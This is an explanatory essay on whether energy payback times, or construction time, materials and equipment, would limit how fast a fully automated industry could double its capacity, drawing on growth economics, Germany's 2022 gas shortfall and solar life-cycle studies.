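# Does energy, or construction time, materials and know-how, limit how fast automated industry can double?

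## What could limit an industry that builds its own machines?

Industry makes things with machines, buildings, power plants, vehicles and computers. Economists call these durable things capital. People still operate, repair and assemble most of it, so the number of workers limits how much capital is worth having. If machines guided by artificial intelligence could do all of that work, including making more machines, industry could expand by copying itself. Some researchers who have tried to estimate how fast it could then grow think its energy supply would slow it down, while others point to construction time, materials, computer chips or know-how.

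Their shared measure is the doubling time, the time an industry takes to double its productive capacity. At a steady growth rate g, compounded continuously, the doubling time is 0.69/g, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. An industry doubles in 23 years if it grows at 3 percent a year, and in one year if it grows at 69 percent.

### Why workers set the pace today

A workshop with one machinist gains little from a second lathe. Trammell and Korinek (2023) generalize this in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economics. Capital accumulates as output grows, because part of each year's output can go into new machines, but output does not turn into workers. Whichever is scarcer, capital or workers, then limits production. Rich countries have kept growing because new technology makes each worker about 2 percent more productive each year.

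In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, relates the same constraint to investment. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder attributes this to the fixed workforce, since additional factories would have nobody to staff them. The fixed workforce is probably not the whole explanation, because people also like to consume, but it does explain why a country could not double its industry every year or two just by saving more.

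Full automation removes the constraint because robots and computers are themselves capital, which industry can make. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek review, machines can replace workers completely and output is AK + BL, where K is capital, L is labour, and A and B are their productivities. A is then the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If owners reinvest a share s of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, capital grows at the rate sA − d. With machines that each build one machine a year and a 5 percent annual wear-out rate, the stock doubles in about nine months if all output is reinvested. It takes 4.6 years if only a fifth is reinvested, which is roughly today's share.

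An industry can build its own machines without any individual robot copying itself. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes an array of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and that can replicate only as a group. Growth can also speed up before automation is complete. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people.

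Engineers were designing systems that build their own machines long before current AI. In the early 1980s NASA proposed a 100-ton lunar factory that would copy itself in a year. In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt designed a colony of small desert robots, which they called auxons. Some auxons would scrape up topsoil, others would carry it to electric ovens that separate out the metals and silicon, and others would turn these into parts and solar panels (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). The colony would double every three to six months. Lackner and Wendt began by looking for a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Lackner told Discover (*Robot, Build Thyself*) that buying the necessary machinery would bankrupt anyone who tried, so the machines would have to build copies of themselves.

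In the economists' formula, the single number A stands for everything one machine needs to make another: steel, parts, time, instructions and power. Lemoine (2025) argues in *Climbing the Energy Ladder* that growth models with robots generally ignore power. Robots need energy to run, so a scarce supply could stop the growth that the models predict.

### From payback time to doubling time

A product's embodied energy is the total energy used to make it, from mining the ore to final assembly. It is usually given in megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, and 3.6 MJ equal one kilowatt-hour. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to deliver as much energy as was used to build it.

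Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with an imaginary solar panel that takes 100 MJ to make from raw materials and yields 10 MJ a day. Its payback time, the time it takes to yield as much energy as was used to make it, is ten days. (Real silicon panels at large solar plants take about a year, according to the same series.) Suppose an industry owns N of these imaginary panels and puts all their energy into making more. They yield 10N MJ a day, enough for N/10 new panels, so the stock grows at a rate of one-tenth per day. For any payback time T, the same reasoning gives a growth rate of 1/T and a doubling time of 0.69T, which is about seven days for the imaginary panel.

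A field of solar panels can double in less than ten days because new panels start supplying energy before the old ones have produced as much as it took to make them. A single panel would need ten days to supply the energy for a second. A field of 1,000 panels supplies enough for 100 more on the first day, the resulting 1,100 supply enough for 110 on the next, and the field reaches 2,000 in about a week.

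As long as the panels are the only source of energy, growth cannot exceed 1/T, and in practice it will fall short. Kessides and Wade (2010), in *Towards a Sustainable Global Energy Supply Infrastructure*, derived a fuller version for power plants of every type. They included the share s of net output that goes back into construction, the average construction time B and the service life L. Their result, rearranged, is

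(g + 1/L)(1 + gB) = s/T

If all output goes back into construction, building is instant and nothing wears out, this reduces to g = 1/T.

Construction time is one example of a lag, the delay between committing materials or energy to new capital and that capital starting to produce. If the ten-day panel also takes ten days to build, the formula gives a doubling time of about 11 days instead of seven. If four-fifths of the power also goes to other uses, the doubling time rises to about 41 days. Neither figure includes the energy needed to build the factories that make the panels, which would lengthen the doubling time further. So 0.69T is the minimum doubling time and a poor forecast of the actual one.

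An industry can beat this minimum if it draws energy from outside, as solar and wind have. Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University found that around 2008 the solar industry used 75 percent more energy to make and install panels than its panels produced, according to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013). By the simple formula, it was growing at roughly 1.75 times the rate its own output could have supported, and other energy sources covered the difference. World wind capacity grew by 28 to 42 percent every year from 1998 to 2002, although Kessides and Wade calculated that turbines of the time could have supported growth of only about 23 percent a year, even if all their output had gone into new turbines.

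Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010), in *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth*, define a critical growth rate at which a set of power plants leaves no energy for other users. Above that rate, the set consumes more energy than it delivers, even if each plant performs well over its lifetime. Only an industry that is small relative to the surrounding economy can keep growing faster than this.

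### Two meanings of "energy is the limit"

People who call energy the limit may mean that physical law sets a minimum no design can beat. Turning ore, sand or air into a finished material takes at least a certain amount of energy, known as the thermodynamic floor. A solar cell also needs an absorbing layer at least a few hundred nanometres thick to capture sunlight. A cell therefore needs some minimum time to generate the energy used to make it, however good the engineering.

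They may instead mean that a shortage of energy slows growth at a given moment, with the equipment that exists then. Energy is then the binding limit, meaning that easing it would speed growth, while easing the others would change little. Unlike a physical floor, which is permanent, a shortage can slow industry in one decade and be gone in the next.

Binder finds that with current technology the energy sectors take longer to reproduce themselves than any others, yet he estimates that a purpose-built solar power system could have a payback time of days. Removing one limit may speed growth only a little before another takes over. In his economy-wide model, making all energy free raises the maximum growth rate by only about 30 percent, because machine tools and steel then become the constraint.

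The same ambiguity came up in the comments on the online version of *The Industrial Explosion*. One reader cited published payback times of one to four years for solar panels and called them a "hard limit" on how fast a solar-powered factory could copy itself. That reader put the minimum at a year, but with the factor of 0.69, a growing fleet of the best of those panels could double in about eight months. Another reader replied that no physical law requires a year rather than a day or two, and gave duckweed as an example of a plant that doubles that fast. The two claims are compatible, because the first is about panels that factories make now and the second is about any panel that could exist.

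Duckweed is weaker evidence than it seems because it cannot generate electricity or move energy over long distances, a limitation Binder observes in fast-growing algae. The first reader accepted that payback times could probably fall a good deal, but expected them to stop falling once panels became too fragile to survive a windstorm.

Energy could also limit how large industry eventually gets, as well as how fast it grows. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy rather than raw materials to cap the number of robots the Earth can hold, because producing much more energy than the planet receives from the sun would overheat it. Present energy consumption is far below that cap. Trammell and Korinek put it at less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the surface.

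### The two positions

Davidson and Hadshar, and later Binder, expect the pace to depend eventually on how quickly factories can produce more factories, rather than on energy. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively put the first doublings at about a year and think later ones could take days or weeks. They argue that shortages of particular resources have never capped economic growth, because people used less, found substitutes or got better at mining, and they see no reason for this to change once robots do the work. Jarvis and King (2023) summarise an older argument among economists that energy plays a minor role in growth because it makes up a small part of production costs. Binder calculates from statistics that an automated economy using existing production methods could double roughly every year. He also makes an engineering argument that solar equipment designed to last one year instead of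 twenty-five needs far less material, and he thinks an energy system built this way could double in weeks. He considers robots, vehicles and chips, with their long supply chains, more plausible obstacles at that point, though he says they are harder to reason about from first principles.

The case for energy as the limit assumes an industry that cannot buy power from the human economy and must build its power supply from its own output. The reader who called payback time a hard limit made this argument and added that the published figures leave out storage. Aluminium smelters and chip factories cannot tolerate long shutdowns, so a solar-powered factory would have to build storage as well as panels to copy itself, which this reader expected to take years. Another reader doubted the historical argument because for most of history people lived at the limit of what their land could support, which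 may have been largely a limit on energy. Designers of self-replicating factories count the power supply as part of what the system must copy, as the physicists Lackner and Wendt did with their solar array. Their doubling time was only a few months, but they relied on common elements partly because extracting rare ones would mean processing much more soil, which would use more energy and slow the colony's growth. In Lemoine's economic model, robots and solar energy produce more robots and more panels. Energy and output per person can then keep rising without new technology, but only if the panels yield enough energy relative to what it takes to make them.

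## Does energy's small share of cost show that it is not the limit?

Economists who doubt that energy limits growth point out that manufacturers spend far more on parts, wages and equipment than on energy. The strongest version of their argument is that a machine's price covers everything that went into it, including the energy bought by the maker's suppliers and by their suppliers in turn. If energy accounts for 5 percent of that price, doubling the price of energy makes the machine only 5 percent more expensive. An industry that builds machines with machines would give up slightly more output for each new one and could keep growing at nearly the same rate. The price of electricity also covers the cost of building power stations, so the argument does not obviously leave out the energy supply's own need for equipment. Binder argues similarly that because mining makes up about 1 percent of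 output, even large increases in its cost would slow an automated economy very little.

### What manufacturers pay for energy

American manufacturers spent $191.7 billion on energy in 2022, according to the US Energy Information Administration's survey report *Expenditures for purchased energy sources, 2022* (2025). The US Census Bureau's *2021 Annual Survey of Manufactures Now Available* (2022) reports that their 2021 sales were $6.1 trillion, so energy cost them about 3 percent of sales. That spending includes oil and gas products that chemical companies turn into plastics instead of burning. Without the largest group of these, hydrocarbon gas liquids, the share is about 2.5 percent.

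Individual industries differ widely from the average. The table below also gives energy use per dollar of sales, converted to megajoules, from EIA's *Consumption ratios of fuel, 2022* (2026).

| US industry, 2022 | Energy bought ($ billion) | Energy used per dollar of sales (MJ) | Energy as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 191.7 | 2.5 | about 3% |
| Iron and steel mills | about 11.0 | 8.4 | about 9% |
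| Aluminium | at least 2.2 | 2.8 | about 3% |
| Semiconductors | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2–3% |
| Machinery | 3.1 | 0.4 | about 1% |
| Car plants | 1.0 | 0.2 | about 0.5% at most |

EIA withholds the totals for steel and aluminium to protect individual companies, so those two bills include only the fuels it publishes. The shares for steel and for all manufacturing divide the 2022 bill by 2021 sales. The last four shares are estimates that multiply energy use per dollar by a rough energy price. For semiconductors, machinery and cars, that price comes from each industry's electricity bill and the amount of electricity EIA records it receiving. For aluminium, it is the steelmakers' average, about $11 per gigajoule (GJ, or 1,000 MJ).

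Three percent looks low for aluminium, which has a reputation for using enormous amounts of electricity. But plants that roll, extrude or remelt metal, rather than extract it from ore, pay nearly half of the category's electricity bill. An industry that doubled every year or so could rely less on scrap, because it would have few worn-out goods compared with what it was building. Its aluminium, and probably its steel, would therefore take more energy than today's averages suggest.

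Energy's share of sales is also too low because adding up all manufacturers' sales counts some materials more than once. A car company's sales, for example, include the value of steel already counted in the steelmaker's sales, while the energy used to make that steel is counted only once. Value added avoids this by subtracting purchased materials and parts from sales. Manufacturers use 2.3 times as much energy per dollar of value added as per dollar of sales, which would put energy at about 7 percent of value added.

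A car illustrates the difference between the energy a manufacturer buys and the energy used to make its materials. Suppose the car weighs 1,500 kg, sells for $30,000 and took 100 MJ per kilogram to make, counting from the ore, or 150 GJ in total. At $5 to $10 per GJ, that energy cost $750 to $1,500, or 2.5 to 5 percent of the car's price. At the $11 per GJ that steelmakers paid, it would be 5.5 percent. The car plant itself uses only about 6 GJ per car, according to the table. Nearly all the rest was used to make the steel, aluminium, glass, plastic and components that the plant bought.

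This calculation works only with fuel prices, because estimates of embodied energy usually count electricity as primary energy (the fuel needed to generate it) rather than as delivered electricity. Machinery makers paid about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, or $30 per GJ delivered. Pricing all 150 GJ at that rate would wrongly put energy at 15 percent of the car's price.

So the cost-share argument is right that energy is a small share of cost. Energy seems to make up between 2.5 and 7 percent of the cost of most manufactured goods once purchased materials are included, whether the estimate starts from company accounts or from physical quantities.

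### From a small share to a small effect

Economists get from a small share to a small effect by a result known as Hulten's theorem, which Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains without the mathematics. It applies to an economy in which every business takes market prices as given. If one industry becomes slightly less productive, total output falls by that percentage multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP:

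change in output (%) = industry's sales / GDP × change in its productivity (%)

If oil sales are 2 percent of GDP and oil producers get 1 percent less out of the same wells and equipment, GDP falls by 0.02 percent. The length of supply chains and the availability of substitutes make no difference. This is because each buyer uses oil up to the point where one more barrel is worth just what it costs, so the price measures what any buyer would lose by having one barrel less.

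Energy's small share of cost does not measure how much buyers would lose if they had half as much energy. They would give up the least valuable uses first, so each further cut would hurt more. After a series of supply shocks, oil sales rose from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980. By Baqaee's account, a shock of a given size would have done four times as much damage at the end of that period as at the beginning. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, found that allowing for such effects almost triples the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. In EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, they compare US electricity producers with the retailer Walmart. Both have sales of roughly 3 percent of GDP, but few people would expect a large disruption to each to have the same consequences, because Walmart's customers can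 shop elsewhere.

### Germany without Russian gas

In 2022, the importance of substitutes became a political question in Germany. The country had been importing more than half of its gas from Russia, and gas accounted for about 1 percent of national spending. Two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Moll, Schularick, Zachmann and several colleagues predicted that a complete cutoff would reduce output by 1 to 3 percent in the first year, a forecast the three revisit in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cutoff could destroy the whole economy, and the chancellor called the economists' use of mathematical models irresponsible.

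Much of the dispute concerned a single number, the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how readily users replace gas with other things when it becomes scarce. In the simplest version of the economists' model, gas has a cost share a and the supply of everything else stays fixed. If G is the gas supply and Y is output, both relative to their starting levels, then

Y = [a·G^(−ρ) + 1 − a]^(−1/ρ), where ρ = 1/σ − 1

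If gas has a share of 1 percent and nothing can replace it (σ = 0), a 20 percent cut in gas lowers output by 20 percent, despite the small share. At σ = 1, the loss is 0.2 percent, as Hulten's theorem would suggest. Even at σ = 0.05, where gas is still very hard to replace, the loss falls to 2.7 percent.

Industry leaders thought gas was irreplaceable because it often is in a given furnace. Moll and colleagues argue that the same is not true of a whole economy, which can make less glass, import it or use something else. Substitution also gets easier with time. A glassmaker probably cannot switch a melting furnace from gas to oil overnight, but at least one German company made the switch when it had more time.

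Russia reduced its gas deliveries in June 2022 and shut its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. From July to the following March, Germany lost supplies equal to 41 percent of its usual consumption, but it used only about 20 percent less gas because other countries sold it more. GDP grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, fell by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Industry used 26 percent less gas. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, paper and metals fell by nearly 20 percent, while the rest of industry declined only slightly.

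Nobody can observe what German GDP would have been with Russian gas, so these figures do not measure the loss directly. Moll and colleagues estimate it from the rise in gas's share of spending, from about 1 percent to about 4 percent. In effect, they multiply the average of the old and new shares by the percentage cut in imports. For a 30 percent cut, this gives a loss of about 1 percent. They are judging their own forecast, but a 12 percent loss is very hard to reconcile with the data, since it would mean Germany would otherwise have grown by around 12 percent. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, also concluded that they were right. He added that good policy was essential, because such models assume that governments leave price signals and incentives in place.

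The German case is good evidence that a trading economy can lose a large part of a cheap but important input without collapsing. It is weaker evidence about an industry that has to supply itself, because Germany could import what it lacked. Germany replaced most of the missing gas with gas from elsewhere, and companies also imported products that take a lot of gas to make, such as ammonia.

The cut was also moderate compared with the shortfall that rapid growth could cause. If an industry doubles its machines while its power supply stays the same, it has half as much energy per machine. In the formula above, with the same 1 percent share and σ = 0.05, halving the energy supply reduces output by 36 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for a cut of one-fifth. An industry that doubled everything except energy would therefore increase its output by only 27 percent. This probably exaggerates the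 problem, because most equipment in a fast-growing industry is new and engineers could design it to use less energy. But it does show that a small cost share can protect output much less against a large energy shortfall than against a moderate one.

### How much equipment energy ties up

The main objection to the cost-share argument is that a cost share measures what an industry pays for energy, but how fast the industry can grow depends on how much equipment it must build first. Supplying energy takes an unusually large amount of equipment. This objection would apply even if energy were never scarce.

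Another illustrative case is a solar plant that costs $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity, yields 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt and lasts 25 years. At 5 percent interest, it must earn about $70 a year per kilowatt to cover its cost, so its electricity sells for 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The plant therefore costs about 14 times its yearly revenue. By contrast, US manufacturers hold about $2 of physical capital for each dollar of value they add in a year, going by the official statistics that Forethought uses to estimate how fast robots could multiply.

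Now suppose that energy makes up 5 percent of the plant's cost, about the same share as in the car. That is $50, which buys around 1,430 kilowatt-hours at the plant's own price, and the plant needs between eight and nine months to deliver that much. The general rule is

energy payback time = energy's share of the plant's cost × cost of the plant / yearly revenue

or 0.05 × 14.3 = 0.71 years. Multiplied by 0.69, that gives a minimum doubling time of about six months for plants that must supply their own energy. The cost share does affect this limit, but only after it has been multiplied by 14.

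The price of 3.5 cents also depends on the economy growing slowly. If owners could double their capital every year by investing it in other machines, none would put it into a solar plant for a 5 percent return. The plant would have to earn about 69 percent of its cost each year, so its electricity would sell for about 35 cents, ten times as much. Everything made with capital would become more expensive relative to the capital itself, but the prices of goods that need less capital would rise less. Energy's share of costs would therefore increase with the growth rate, even if no technology changed and no fuel ran short. A share measured in an economy growing at 2 or 3 percent a year is likely to be too low for one that doubles annually.

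Baqaee also warns that Hulten's theorem cannot be applied naively to long-run outcomes, because capital income differs from investment, which is what owners spend on replacing and expanding their capital. In the United States, capital income is about 35 percent of GDP and investment about 20 percent. In a trade-war model by Baqaee and a colleague, for example, US consumption falls by 0.6 percent if the capital stock stays fixed and by as much as 2.6 percent if it can adjust.

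This objection to the cost-share argument is strong for an industry that runs on solar power and much weaker for one that can burn coal and gas. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Binder uses US statistics to calculate how long each industry's capital would take to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. An electricity industry built from today's solar panels would take 1.6 years, about 30 times as long as steel. The existing mix of power stations would take only about a month, much the same as machine tools. Power stations that burn fuel need less equipment for each unit of electricity, although the fuel supply also has to expand. Even with the existing mix, Binder calculates that free energy would make growth 30 percent faster, several times what one might expect from a cost share of 2.5 to 7 percent.

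A small cost share shows that an industry with access to a large energy market can afford the energy it needs. If energy is 5 percent of its costs, tripling the energy price raises those costs by only 10 percent, and the industry can outbid most other users. But it still needs someone with power to sell, which is why data centres can run short of electricity they could easily pay for. The cost share doesn't show how quickly an industry could build its own power supply. That depends on how much energy it takes to build power plants and the factories that make them, and on how soon the plants generate that much energy.

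## How long does today's industry take to earn back its energy?

Energy payback times come from life-cycle studies, which add up the energy used at every stage from quarrying the raw materials to installing the finished product and, usually, scrapping it. Solar power has the most recent studies of this kind.

### Solar plants

*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth 2026), a German survey of the industry, puts the energy payback time of current solar systems at about one year, depending on location. Manufacturers have shortened it by using less silicon per watt, and over ten years have raised the efficiency of commercial panels from about 17 percent to almost 25 percent.

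Energy payback time depends heavily on location. An earlier edition of the survey found that the same Chinese-made rooftop panel needed 0.44 years to pay back its energy in India and 1.42 years in Canada, according to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021). pv Europe gives 1 to 1.3 years for Europe. India is sunnier than Canada, but not three times as sunny, so much of the gap probably comes from how the survey converts electricity into fuel, which depends on the local power grid.

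In the most detailed recent account, *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems*, Smith, Sekar and colleagues (2024) modelled a 100-megawatt US plant that starts operating in 2024, with panels that turn to follow the sun. With average imported panels, the plant takes 0.6 years in Kansas to generate as much energy as it required. Across all the cases they modelled, the time ranges from 0.5 years in Phoenix to 1.2 years in Seattle.

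The Kansas figure includes a credit for the energy that recycled glass and metal will save when the plant closes, 30 years after it opens. The credit is reasonable in a study of environmental impact, but an industry that doubles every year or two would get almost no benefit from it, because it needs the energy now and has few old panels to recycle.

### One plant, two payback times

Power stations that burn fuel turn about a third of its energy into electricity. Life-cycle studies therefore usually credit a solar plant with the fuel it saves rather than the electricity it delivers. In Kansas, where the grid converts primary energy into electricity at 32.3 percent efficiency, each megajoule of electricity from the panels counts as about three megajoules of primary energy.

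The Kansas plant takes 0.07 MJ of primary energy for every megajoule of electricity it generates over 30 years. Its embodied energy therefore equals 0.07 × 30, or 2.1 years of electricity output. Multiplying by 0.323 gives 0.68 years, close to the published 0.6. (Rounding explains part of the difference, and new panels produce more than old ones.) So the same plant has a payback time of about seven months or about two years, depending on how one counts its output.

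Central Europe is a second example. Beck (2026), in *Photovoltaics beyond the panel*, cites recent estimates of 13,600 to 14,800 MJ of primary energy per kilowatt of peak capacity. A large solar plant there yields 1.10 to 1.20 megawatt-hours a year for each kilowatt. The table gives both counts, assuming 35 percent grid efficiency for Europe.

| Large solar plant | Source | Payback, output as primary energy (years) | Payback, output as delivered electricity (years) |
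|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2024 | Smith and colleagues | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Kansas, 2024 | Smith and colleagues | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Seattle, 2024 | Smith and colleagues | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Central Europe, 2026 | Beck | 1.1–1.3 | 3.1–3.7 |

Beck attributes the gap between such large energy totals and the shorter payback times in other studies to a broader definition of the supply chain. But the way electricity is counted is enough to explain the gap, since the converted European figure matches the 1 to 1.3 years that pv Europe reports.

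For an industry that runs on its own solar power, the time to earn back its energy lies between the two columns. The last column overstates it because part of the embodied energy is fuel that power stations burned to make electricity for the panel factories. An industry with its own panels would need only that electricity, which is about a third of the fuel's energy. The other column would be right if all the embodied energy were fuel burned to generate electricity. If half of it were, and if electricity could replace the remaining fuel joule for joule, the Kansas plant would earn back its energy in about 1.4 years. Binder's estimate from economic statistics, 1.6 years for a solar-powered electricity industry, also falls between the two columns.

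These totals imply that energy makes up more of a solar plant's cost than the 5 percent assumed in the discussion of cost shares, which was the figure for a car. At $5 to $10 per GJ, the embodied energy in Beck's figures would cost roughly $70 to $150 per kilowatt, or 7 to 15 percent of the cost of a plant at $1,000 per kilowatt. The solar example's estimate of eight or nine months was therefore probably too short.

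### Wind, nuclear and gas

There is less evidence on other power sources. A study of a wind turbine in north-eastern Brazil, cited in the comments on Davidson and Hadshar's paper, found a payback time of about half a year. If the study used the usual primary-energy convention, that is nearly a year and a half in delivered electricity. Beck models a mix of 80 percent wind and 20 percent solar that returns 10.7 to 16 times the energy invested, not counting storage. Over a 30-year life, that is a payback time of roughly two to three years in delivered electricity, including replacement parts. Wind's payback time therefore seems to be in the same range as solar's, and considerably shorter at good sites.

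Nuclear plants have an advantage because they run nearly all the time. A kilowatt of nuclear capacity that operates 90 percent of the year generates about 7,900 kilowatt-hours, seven times as much as a kilowatt of solar panels in Central Europe. As a rough illustration, suppose each kilowatt takes 50 kg of steel and 500 kg of concrete. At Binder's figures of 13 MJ per kilogram for steel and 0.8 for concrete, those materials take about 1 GJ to make, which a kilowatt of capacity generates in two weeks. Precision parts, site work and fuel processing must add a good deal, but the plant would generate even ten times as much energy in less than five months.

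A gas plant is lighter still, but its payback time depends on whether its fuel counts as energy invested. If it does, the plant can never earn back its energy, because it always delivers less energy as electricity than it receives as gas. The same question arises at the gas field. Suppose a field produces 100 units of gas, burns 50 of them to run its own pumps and compressors, and uses 5 units of energy from outside. It delivers ten times the outside energy, but if the gas it burned also counts as energy invested, the 100 units it produced are less than twice the investment.

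In *What Do EROIs Measure?*, Norway and Cavalié (2026) compare three formulas for this ratio and argue that only the one that leaves out a producer's own energy use measures the surplus available to others. Applied to oil and gas production from 1919 to 2007, their approach gives higher returns than the standard formulas. It is also the better guide to growth, because gas that a field burns to run itself reduces the surplus but does not add to the energy needed to build another field. The relevant time is how long the remaining surplus takes to supply the energy for more wells, pipelines and turbines.

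Binder concludes from published estimates that present-day power sources take around a year to earn back the energy used to build them. That figure fits solar and wind better than plants that burn fuel, since he calculates only about a month for the existing American mix. An industry with plenty of gas in the ground would earn back its energy faster than a solar-powered one until the gas ran short or the industry's owners decided to limit emissions.

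### From panels to all machinery

Power plants are only part of what an industry must copy. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's paper proposed a way to estimate the payback time of everything else. It needs just two averages, the embodied energy of equipment per kilogram, e, and the power that each kilogram of equipment handles, p:

T = e / p

A machine that draws more power per kilogram has a shorter payback time, because the formula assumes that all the power goes into making new equipment, so machines that handle more power also produce more. The commenter put e at about 100 MJ per kilogram and p at 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. At 10 watts, a kilogram of machinery needs 10 million seconds, or 116 days, to process 100 MJ. At 1 watt, it needs 3.2 years. Multiplying by 0.69 gives a minimum doubling time of between 80 days and 2.2 years. The commenter described the result as "several months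 to a year", which covers only part of that range.

When asked for sources, the commenter named design studies for a self-copying lunar factory and for asteroid-mining probes, and said that estimates for a complete industry on Earth were rare. So neither input is a measurement of existing industry, but both can be roughly checked.

The commenter's figure of 100 MJ per kilogram looks high for heavy machinery. By Binder's figures, copper takes 37 MJ per kilogram and aluminium 76, so the materials for a machine that is 80 percent steel, 10 percent copper and 10 percent aluminium would take about 22 MJ per kilogram, not counting the energy to shape and assemble the parts. The commenter's figure is much closer for solar equipment. If panels, mounts and cables together weigh about 120 kg per kilowatt, a plausible weight for a large plant, Beck's totals come to 110 to 125 MJ per kilogram. Such a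 plant would deliver only about 1 watt per kilogram in Central Europe and 2 in a sunny desert, which is at the bottom of the commenter's range.

Factory equipment also seems to be near the bottom. American manufacturers use about 5.8 MJ of energy a year per dollar of value added, according to the EIA survey, and Forethought's figures imply that they hold about $2.10 of physical capital per dollar of value added. If that capital costs $20 per kilogram, about the same as a car, each kilogram uses roughly 1.8 watts. This is a crude estimate, because precision machines cost far more than $20 per kilogram and factory buildings far less. It suggests an energy payback time of 1.8 years if making the equipment takes 100 MJ per kilogram, and about five months if it takes 22 MJ.

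Factories could shorten the payback time by leaving less equipment idle. The commenter assumed almost perfect scheduling, in which a smelter processes exactly as much ore as the excavators dig up, and pointed out that excavators are now parked most of the time. Running a machine for twice as many hours doubles its average power and halves its payback time. But smelters and chemical plants, which use much of the energy, already run around the clock, so the gain for industry as a whole would be smaller.

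An industry that supplies its own power must build both the machines and the power plants that run them. Their payback times add up, because the same energy has to pay for both:

T = T(machines) + T(power plants)

The commenter made the same point, suggesting that the total would be about twice the payback time of the solar panels. The machines take five months to 1.8 years to earn back their energy, and a solar plant in Kansas takes 0.6 to 2.1 years, so the total is about one to four years. The shortest possible doubling time is then between eight months and 2.7 years. That is consistent with Forethought's tentative estimate of about a year for the first doublings, but industry could hardly double much faster than that with current equipment.

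The result also depends on which structures the industry has to copy. According to the same commenter, everything humans have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. The world uses about 18 terawatts, or less than 0.02 watts per kilogram of that mass, which is far below the range for machinery. Most of the mass is concrete, gravel and brick, which take little energy to make. If rebuilding everything took an average of 2 MJ per kilogram, it would require about four years of the world's energy use. An industry without human workers could do without most of the houses and roads, but would still need foundations, warehouses and some way to move heavy goods.

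### Power that goes to other uses

All these limits assume that the industry puts every spare joule into expansion. If a share u of its power goes to other uses, the maximum growth rate falls to

g = (1 − u) / T

The quantity u includes power for homes, for goods that people consume, and for computers doing work unrelated to expansion, such as answering questions for customers. It excludes the power that steelworks and panel factories use to make new equipment, because life-cycle studies already count that as embodied energy.

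An industry that takes two years to earn back its energy could double in 1.4 years if it reinvested all the energy it produces. If half its power goes elsewhere, the doubling time is 2.8 years. If four-fifths does, which is roughly the share of today's output that people consume, it is 6.9 years. At that slower pace, wear also matters. Equipment that lasts 25 years needs replacing at 4 percent a year, which reduces growth from 10 to 6 percent a year and lengthens the doubling time to nearly 12 years. Diverting power can therefore change the doubling time more than the choice between counting primary and delivered energy does.

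A solar-powered industry that served its human customers first would grow slowly even if its technology allowed it to double every year. It could grow considerably faster without any new invention if its owners postponed consumption.

### The argument over solar payback

The reader who called solar payback a hard limit relied on a 2015 meta-analysis of studies published between 2000 and 2013, which found average payback times of one to four years. Large American solar plants now take 0.5 to 1.2 years on the same primary-energy basis. The old range happens to be close to the present one for delivered electricity, so it is still a fair guide for an industry that has to run on its own panels, even though it is based on outdated technology.

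The critic raised the one-year minimum to several years to allow for the factory and its energy storage. The sum of the two payback times shows that including the factory does lengthen the minimum. But eight months is still possible at the favourable end of the range, so current data support "probably more than a year" better than a strict one-year minimum.

Storage strengthens the critic's case, though how much is hard to say. In Beck's model, one hour of battery storage reduces the energy return of the wind and solar mix from 10.7–16 to 7.1–12.5. With 24 hours of battery storage, the return falls to 0.7–2.3, and at the lower end the system never returns the energy put into it. Backup from stored hydrogen gives a higher return than 24 hours of batteries, at 3.4–7.7.

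These benchmarks use fixed amounts of storage rather than optimised designs, and they apply to a region with long, dark winters. They also include replacement batteries, whereas an industry that doubles every two years has to supply only the first set before it doubles. A desert factory that did its most power-intensive work by day could manage with much less storage. Even so, the payback time of a solar plant without storage is an underestimate for an industry whose smelters have to stay hot overnight.

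One reply held that fusion would probably outperform solar, and the critic largely agreed. Even without fusion, a limit on solar power need not limit industry, because nuclear fission and gas can also supply energy. No fusion plant supplies a power grid, so fusion's energy payback time can't be measured. Binder also expects fusion plants to be large and slow to build.

Duckweed, the same reply's other example, has published doubling times of 1.3 to 4.5 days. The commenter who proposed the watts-per-kilogram estimate thought that organisms grow quickly mainly because their materials take so little energy to make, only around 1 MJ per kilogram. That figure is roughly right for duckweed too, because the plant is about 95 percent water. If each kilogram handles 1 to 10 watts, the formula gives a doubling time of about one to eight days, which fits the published range well.

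Duckweed may therefore handle no more power per kilogram than machinery, and grow about a hundred times faster because each kilogram of its tissue takes about a hundredth of the energy to make. It takes carbon, water and salts from its surroundings, while industry has to extract metals from rock. Duckweed shows that a system powered by sunlight can double in days, but one made of steel, copper and silicon may not be able to unless engineers find a way to use far less of those materials.

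The distinction between current and possible panels is the strongest part of the reply, because manufacturers have had no reason to make panels that take as little energy as possible to produce but don't last as long. The limit implied by the critic's figures still applies to an industry that has to start with the equipment now on sale, until it can make something better.

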